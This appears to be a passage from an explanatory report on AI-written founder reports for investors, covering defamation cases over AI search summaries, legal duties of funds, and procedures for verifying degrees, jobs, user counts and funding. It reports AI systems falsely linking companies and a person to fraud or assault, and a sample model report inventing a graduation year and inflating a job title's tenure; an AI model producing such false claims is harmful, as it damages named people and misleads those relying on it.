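Late in 2024, sales staff at Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to the company's complaint, as summarised by PPC Land, former customers said Google searches had led them to believe it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River sued Google for defamation in March 2025, blaming Google's AI for the false statements.

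An AI-generated Google summary also linked two Munich publishers to fraud when someone searched for them and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam", according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The summary confused them with other companies that were under suspicion. It described the supposed scheme and advised readers what to do about it. The publishers sent Google a formal warning, but a search on 10 February 2026 still produced much the same answer, according to PPC Land's account of the court record.

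No comparable case about a founder is on record, though funds already have tools that could produce one. Some firms that Hellmann and colleagues interviewed connect founders to past companies and news to flag possible fraud or reputational damage. A single wrong connection could attribute another company's scandal to Keller. Wolf River's customers told the company why they had left, but a fund has little reason to tell a founder that it rejected her over an alleged fraud, so its polite refusal would look like any other.

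The search query also played a part in Munich, because asking whether a company is a scam invites an answer about scams. An investor who asks a model for "red flags about Maria Keller" similarly invites red flags, and Kroll's list suggests that the model may produce some.

### What a fund owes its own investors

If a fund relies on a false founder report and loses money, the loss falls mainly on its limited partners, who are the pension funds, endowments and wealthy families whose money it invests. Aran and Packin set out what limited partners could claim under the law of Delaware, which governs most American venture funds.

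By default, the fund's managers owe their investors a duty of care, which usually includes gathering the important facts before a large investment. Delaware lets the partnership agreement weaken or remove that duty, and most agreements protect managers from liability for honest mistakes. Courts generally enforce such clauses between sophisticated parties, but the agreement cannot remove the basic obligation to deal in good faith. A manager who reasonably believed one false sentence about Keller's degree would therefore probably not be liable.

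A fund that never checked its reports would be in a weaker position. Delaware courts can hold company directors liable for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, and investors might argue that fund managers have a similar duty to maintain a working system for evaluating companies. Aran and Packin think investors would have to meet a very high legal standard to win with this argument. The managers could reply that spending less on checks was a business decision, which courts are reluctant to second-guess. Limited partners also rarely sue, partly because they want to be invited into the next fund.

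The safest claim against a fund is that it broke a promise to its investors. If a fund tells them that its staff confirm every founder's employment history, but a model does the work and nobody checks it, the statement may be an actionable misrepresentation. Funds seldom promise anything so specific, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission's examination priorities for 2024 included whether private funds' due diligence matched their own policies and disclosures.

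People outside the fund have less legal recourse. After FTX failed, a class action accused Sequoia and two other firms of lending the exchange credibility while neglecting their checks or overlooking warning signs. Such a claim would make funds responsible to people who trusted a company because a famous fund had backed it, but the law in this area is still undeveloped.

A consultant who writes a founder report for an investor must deliver what the contract promises and, in most legal systems, take reasonable professional care. Using a model to write the draft does not obviously change these duties. In the Deloitte case, no court ruled on this question or on what a client can recover for an AI error, because Deloitte settled privately with the department.

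### What a founder can demand

European law gives a founder like Keller some rights even though she has no contract with the investor. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that holds personal data must take reasonable steps to keep it accurate. Keller can ask a fund for a copy of the data it holds about her and require it to correct a false degree or job, whether a person or a model made the error. A fund that collects information about her from other sources must also tell her within a month, with some exceptions. Without that notice, she may not know there is anything to correct. The regulation protects people, not businesses, so it does not cover her company's user count.

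It is less clear how these rights apply to a rating, because Keller can prove that she graduated in 2015 and not 2014 but can't prove that an 8.7 should be a 9.1. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency Schufa, the European Union's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies on it heavily. This could matter for funds that automatically reject low-scoring applicants. It remains unsettled whether losing a chance of investment affects a founder significantly enough, and whether the restriction applies when the applicant is formally the company.

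The closest American law is the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It requires agencies that sell reports about individuals to follow reasonable procedures for accuracy, and customers who refuse someone because of a report to tell that person. The act covers reports used for personal credit, insurance, employment and certain other purposes. An investor who researches Keller with a chatbot for her own use doesn't sell reports, so the act's duties for agencies almost certainly don't apply to her.

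A business that regularly sells founder reports is a harder case. Much like the agencies the act covers, it collects information about people's character and reputation for a fee. But buying shares in a company is a commercial transaction, and American courts have often treated reports for purely commercial purposes as outside the act. The answer could change if the buyer also intends to employ the founder. JPMorgan hired Javice as part of the Frank deal, and a background report bought from an agency to decide on that hire would look much more like an employment check.

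### Who answers for a false accusation

On 28 May 2026, the Munich court held Google directly liable for the false summaries about the two publishers. Each further violation carries a penalty of up to €250,000, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google had argued that users could follow the links and check for themselves, and that everyone knows not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the judges rejected this defence because the summary was a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign it was unreliable.

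If other courts agree, the makers of founder-report tools won't escape responsibility just by adding links. But UTS describes the ruling as preliminary, and Google said it would appeal. The ruling also concerns a public search engine. A court might treat a private report differently, since only one investor reads it and she may have agreed to terms that warn about errors.

American courts have not settled the question either. In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue a lawsuit over false statements by Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, including accusations of sexual assault. The judge called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law", according to Claims Journal (2026). The ruling only allows Starbuck to try to prove his case.

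The investor may be liable as well as the software company. If she sends a possible co-investor a report that falsely accuses Keller of fraud, defamation law generally does not excuse her just because someone else wrote it. Many American states protect messages sent in good faith between people with a shared business interest, but she could lose that protection if she sent the report despite serious doubts about the accusation.

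## Checking a report against records

An investor can settle most claims in a founder report only with records the founder doesn't control, as was the case with Charlie Javice's user count. Universities, employers, company registers and payment firms hold such records, but many won't answer an investor they don't know. The founder can usually get an answer by ordering a certificate or signing a consent form. A model searching the web can do neither, so an investor who wants to check a degree or job title will probably need the founder's help.

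### Degrees

A university's registrar keeps the definitive record of its graduates. Many American colleges have the National Student Clearinghouse confirm degrees for them. The Clearinghouse's *Verification Request FAQs* list employers, lenders, schools and graduates among those who may request verification. They do not list investors, and the Clearinghouse refuses requests from private investigators. But Maria Keller can order a certificate of her own degree and forward it to the investor. The certificate gives her name, the university, the title of the degree and the award date.

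A forwarded PDF is easy to alter, so an investor with doubts may want to ask the registrar directly. US federal rules, reproduced by FindLaw, let a college disclose basic "directory" information about former students unless they opted out while enrolled. East Texas A&M University's *Confidentiality of Student Records and FERPA* puts degrees, majors and graduation dates in this category, so its registrar may confirm a degree without the graduate's consent, but does not have to. Other universities, including the University of Pennsylvania (*Third Party Verification Requests*), send outside enquirers to the Clearinghouse.

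The British equivalent is Hedd, which Jisc's *Prospects Hedd* describes as UK higher education's official degree verification service. Hedd's *Frequently asked questions* say that it serves employers, recruitment agencies, notaries, embassies and councils, and that most checks cost £14. The list again omits investors, but background-screening firms use Hedd, so an investor could probably hire one. Graduates can't use Hedd to check their own degrees, but most universities will confirm them online.

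Hedd's FAQs say that not all institutions require consent, but the University of Nottingham's *HEDD Data Collection Notice* makes advance consent a condition of every enquiry. It is simplest to always get signed consent. The consent form from Hedd (2026) must be signed in pen and dated within the last three months.

Hedd checks details that the enquirer supplies, including the dates of attendance. If Keller's deck gives no graduation year, the investor has to get the year from her before Hedd can check it.

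A failed check is weak evidence of a lie. Hedd says the most common reason for a "not verified" result is that the details were too unclear for the university to find the record. Universities also withhold results when a graduate owes them fees. According to the Clearinghouse, a check may also fail because the degree is too recent or predates the college's electronic records. A search for "Keller" could fail simply because Keller studied under another surname.

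A successful check can also mislead if the university is fake. Jisc says its work with enforcement bodies has identified more than 400 bogus institutions. Hedd's database shows whether a British institution is a recognised degree-awarding body, and an investor should check this before trusting a certificate.

### Jobs

Company registers are the easiest records to get because they are free and require nobody's consent. Companies House publishes each director's name, nationality and month and year of birth. Directors who resign stay on the register for as long as the company exists, and the records of a dissolved company remain for 20 years. A separate service, *Search the register of disqualified company directors*, lists people banned from being directors.

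Raspberry Journal's *The AI Due Diligence Checklist* is written for individual investors by someone who promotes a tool for them. It says the team is the area where AI helps least. It recommends testing stories about "successful serial founders" by counting how many of their companies the register lists as active. This is a good use of the register, though a dissolved company may have failed, been sold or never traded.

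The register covers company officers, so it normally won't list a bank's head of payments. The bank can confirm that a founder held the job, but human resources departments often give only dates and a job title, and usually want the founder's written permission first. The investor should ask for every title with its dates, since someone who held the top job for only one of her five years there can truthfully give it as her last title. The investor should ask a former manager what she achieved in the job.

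If the bank won't answer, Keller may be able to provide an employment contract or payslips. In the UK, she can also ask the tax authority for her employment history, which shows employers and dates but not what she did.

LinkedIn is a poor source for confirming Keller's jobs because she writes her own profile, but it is more useful for finding problems. *The AI Due Diligence Checklist* suggests looking up everyone on the pitch deck's team page, since some turn out to be advisers or plan to join only after the funding round.

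### Users

Nobody can check a claim of "1.2 million users" until the founder says what counts as a user and on what date. Suppose that Keller's app has the following figures:

| Measure | Number | Share of registered accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts ever registered, by 31 October 2026 | 1,200,000 | 100% |
| Accounts with a confirmed phone number | 870,000 | 72.5% |
| Accounts that opened the app in October | 140,000 | 11.7% |
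| Accounts that sent money in October | 52,000 | 4.3% |
| Accounts that paid a fee in October | 9,000 | 0.75% |

*Invented figures.*

A founder could call any of these groups "users" without inventing a number, though the largest is 133 times the size of the smallest. The date matters just as much. If 310,000 accounts opened the app in June, during an advertising campaign, a deck from July and a deck from November could give very different figures for monthly users and both be right. The number of accounts ever registered can only rise, so it would not show the fall in monthly users after the campaign.

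Only the company can provide figures from its analytics and billing services. Most of these services let the owner give an investor read-only access, which is much better than a screenshot because the investor can choose the dates and definitions herself. She needs only totals, so the company doesn't have to reveal its customers' names.

Analytics software counts whatever the company's own code sends it. The total may include employees, test accounts and automated traffic, and may count a person with two phones twice. Billing data is harder to inflate, because an outside firm processes the payments and the money should appear in the company's bank account. If the app is free and there are no payments to check, the investor can pick some accounts at random and ask the company to help her contact their owners. The vendor in the Frank sale counted rows in a file, but a few dozen phone calls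 might have shown that the people listed had never used Frank.

### Funding

Many founder reports include claims about money raised, though the passage about Keller does not. British companies have to report newly issued shares to Companies House. According to *Follow companies for free*, a page about the Companies House alert service, the register includes the full filing history and images of the documents. In the United States, a startup that sells shares privately often has to file a short notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission, normally within 15 days of the first sale. The form lists how much the company is offering and how much it has sold. Anyone can read either record without consent.

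Neither Form D filings nor British share filings give a complete record of a startup's funding. Some American startups rely on exemptions that don't require a Form D, and the Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't verify the amounts reported on the form. A loan that will later convert into shares may not appear in British share filings until it converts. A company may also announce a $5 million round when investors have paid $2 million and promised the rest if the company meets its targets. The signed agreements and a bank statement show how much has arrived, but only the company can supply them.

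### From records to a claim table

These records are most useful if the investor collects them before the model writes any prose. The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the founder's identity. Ask for her full name, any earlier surname, her month and year of birth, and links to the profiles that are hers. Compare every new page with these details alone, not with the growing file, because Han and colleagues found that models accept more wrong records as a file grows.
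2. List the claims in a table, with one fact in each row. "Head of payments at a bank for five years" needs separate rows for the employment and for how long she held the title. A row about numbers needs a measure and a date.
3. Copy into each row the passage that supports the claim, and link to it.
4. Mark each claim as confirmed, stated by the founder only, not found, or contradicted.
5. Leave a cell blank if there is nothing to put in it, and tell the model that blanks are acceptable.
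6. Write the prose from the table alone. Put any rating on a separate page, with its criteria.

Here "confirmed" means corroborated and "contradicted" means refuted. "Not found" means that nobody, including the founder, makes the claim in any document the model was given or retrieved. Invented details fall into this last category, and the remedy is to delete them or ask the founder about them.

The first step is now a little easier when a founder is a director of a British company, because directors have had to prove their identity to Companies House since November 2025. Its *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that about 90% of live companies have complied and that the checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. This makes it more likely that a director called Maria Keller is who she says she is. An investor still has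 to check that she is the Maria Keller who sent the deck, but her month and year of birth are usually enough to confirm this.

### The sample passage, claim by claim

Suppose Keller's deck mentions a master's degree in computer science without a year, five years at a bank "including as head of payments", and 1.2 million users. The table below shows what a web search could establish about each claim in the model's sample passage, and what Keller's own records add.

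| Claim | After a web search | After Keller's records |
|---|---|---|
| She has a master's degree in computer science | Founder only | Confirmed by a university certificate |
| She completed it in 2014 | Not found | Contradicted: the certificate gives 2015 |
| She worked at a bank for five years | Founder only | Confirmed by the bank: March 2016 to April 2021 |
| She was head of payments throughout | Not found | Contradicted: the bank says from January 2019 |
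| Her app has 1.2 million users | Founder only | Confirmed for registered accounts, from the company's own system |
| She had launched a product before | Not found | Not found |

*Invented findings. The full table would also hold the passages and links.*

The last row comes from the phrase "proven ability to execute", which implies that Keller has delivered something before. "Exceptionally strong" and "deep domain expertise" are judgements, so they don't belong in the table. Neither does the score of 8.7, which wasn't based on any criteria.

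Both contradicted claims are the model's mistakes. Keller never gave 2014 as her graduation year or said that she ran payments for five years. An investor who compared the original report with the bank's reply, without going back to the deck, might have concluded that she had exaggerated her career.

The rewritten paragraph reads:

> Maria Keller completed a master's degree in computer science in 2015. She worked at a bank from March 2016 to April 2021 and was its head of payments from January 2019. By 31 October 2026, people had registered 1.2 million accounts on her app. In October, the holders of 140,000 of those accounts opened the app, and 9,000 paid a fee. No source shows whether she had launched a product before this one.

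This version is duller than the original but much more useful, because it gives an investor a reason to ask why so few of the people who register come back. Before Keller sends her records, an honest version would be even shorter, but still enough for an investor to decide whether to meet her: she claims in her deck to have a master's degree, five years at a bank and 1.2 million users, and no outside source confirms any of these claims.

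### Whether readers catch the errors

The procedure relies on a person to look at the passages, and experiments suggest that most people won't do so unprompted. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot their own questions and rated how much they trusted its answers, which had zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were taken at random from other people's questions, though relevant links raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants used the mouse to inspect a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (about 10%). They trusted those answers less, possibly because they looked when they already had doubts.

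Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with 4,927 American adults, who read answers to questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Reference links raised trust as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. People with degrees and people who had worked in technology trusted AI answers more than others did, and many investors belong to both groups. Participants in neither experiment had money at stake, so investors may be more careful.

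Length can have a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a model's answers with explanations of different lengths and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The models are now old, but the finding is about readers. A newer study, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), found that the style of explanation made no clear difference to how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. The evidence therefore better supports cutting a founder report from six pages to one than asking the model for a plainer tone.

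People who do check often check the wrong parts of a report. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface for reviewing the work of AI agents that operate a computer. The interface did not meaningfully improve participants' judgement of whether the result was correct, and it made them more confident when they were wrong. They often verified the parts where correctness was easy to see, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. Someone reviewing a report on Keller could confirm that the bank exists without checking what she did there.

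Academic peer reviewers are experts whose task is to find faults, but in a very small survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 said they don't check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one.

### Which steps have been tested

Copying a passage into each row is the best-tested step. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked people to judge facts that a model had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. About 30% of the facts were wrong. Participants had either the full article, the three most relevant paragraphs, or a model's explanation of the answer. Those with the paragraphs judged about as accurately as those with the full article, and faster. Those with the explanation were also fast, but they accepted more of the wrong answers.

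The explanations in that test were unusually biased because the researchers told the model to justify each answer, right or wrong. A model told to look for problems might do less harm. Irons and colleagues also suggest that the full source may be better for complicated answers. A passage is probably enough to confirm a graduation date, but a dispute over who founded a company requires the whole document.

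Copied passages also seemed to help the model that wrote the report in the tests by Hirsch and colleagues.

Some evidence supports splitting claims into single facts. *PeopleSearchBench* had a model split each of 30 search requests into separate conditions five times, and another model judged that the conditions had the same meaning 94.7% of the time. When the checking model disagreed with human reviewers, it was usually stricter. So a model can probably draft the table, but nobody has tested whether writing the table before the prose reduces errors in the prose.

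The other steps have weaker support. Instructions to abstain help, though models still answer too often. Comparing each page with a fixed identity follows from the experiment by Han and colleagues, but they did not test it in this form. Keeping the rating apart from the facts is sensible because it stops readers from treating one as proof of the other, but no experiment supports it. The four marks could also make readers doubt the confirmed claims, since Li and Aral found that highlighting a model's confidence made people trust an answer less, whether the confidence was high or low. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on founder reports.

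A second model can do some of the checking. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system found 71 and the worst 30. Together they found 93, so using two different models is worth the small extra cost. Litvak did not count false alarms, which would take up an investor's time. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. A checker that reads only the finished report will probably miss the same kind of gap, which is a reason to start the claim table from a fixed list of questions.

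### Whether checking cancels the time saved

In the DealsFlow trial, analysts who checked and corrected the model's reports finished in less than half the time it took to write reports by hand. They checked about 12 cited claims against web pages, so a full check of records, which could include phoning banks, would take longer.

*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) gives a rough idea of how long checking takes. Its 22 participants used checking tools on a data-heavy article and took 24 minutes on average to reach six verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict. At that speed, checking a report with 50 separate claims would take more than three hours. That is too long for a first screening, but it is only about 4% of the 81 hours that early-stage firms say they spend on due diligence for each deal.

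Checking in stages makes sense. For a first screening, the deck and a web search are enough to fill in the table, and a person can look at the two or three claims that would change the decision. Degree certificates, employers' replies and access to billing data can wait until the investor is seriously interested. They take days to arrive (Hedd allows three to seven days when a university has to search by hand) but only a few minutes of the investor's time.

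### Founders with little public record

The other objection is that demanding public evidence is unfair to first-time founders. A founder who has sold a company has press coverage and register entries, while a first-time founder may have neither, so the investor would favor the better-known founder by default.

The claim table avoids some of this unfairness by accepting private records. In the example, Keller has no press coverage, but a certificate, a reply from the bank and a login settled almost all the claims. For this to work, claims marked "founder only" or "not found" must lead to a question for the founder, not a lower rating. An automatic filter that rejects founders before anyone asks them for records would bring the unfairness back.

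Some claims can't be checked against records. A former employer may have closed, or a university abroad may not answer. Hedd can check French degrees through a partner and has agreements with Chinese and South African bodies, according to Prospects Luminate's *Prospects Hedd reaches landmark two million verification enquiries* (2026), but many countries have no such link. When a British university withholds a result over unpaid fees, graduates with less money have more trouble getting their degrees confirmed. In these cases, a call to a former classmate or colleague may be the best evidence available, and this should be stated in the table.

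Investors can also be unfair in choosing whom to ask for records. Founders of sought-after companies can refuse and still raise money, so an investor may be tempted to ask only unknown founders. Charlie Javice's company was sought after, which shows that such companies need checking too. The investor should therefore make the same request of every founder who reaches the same stage.
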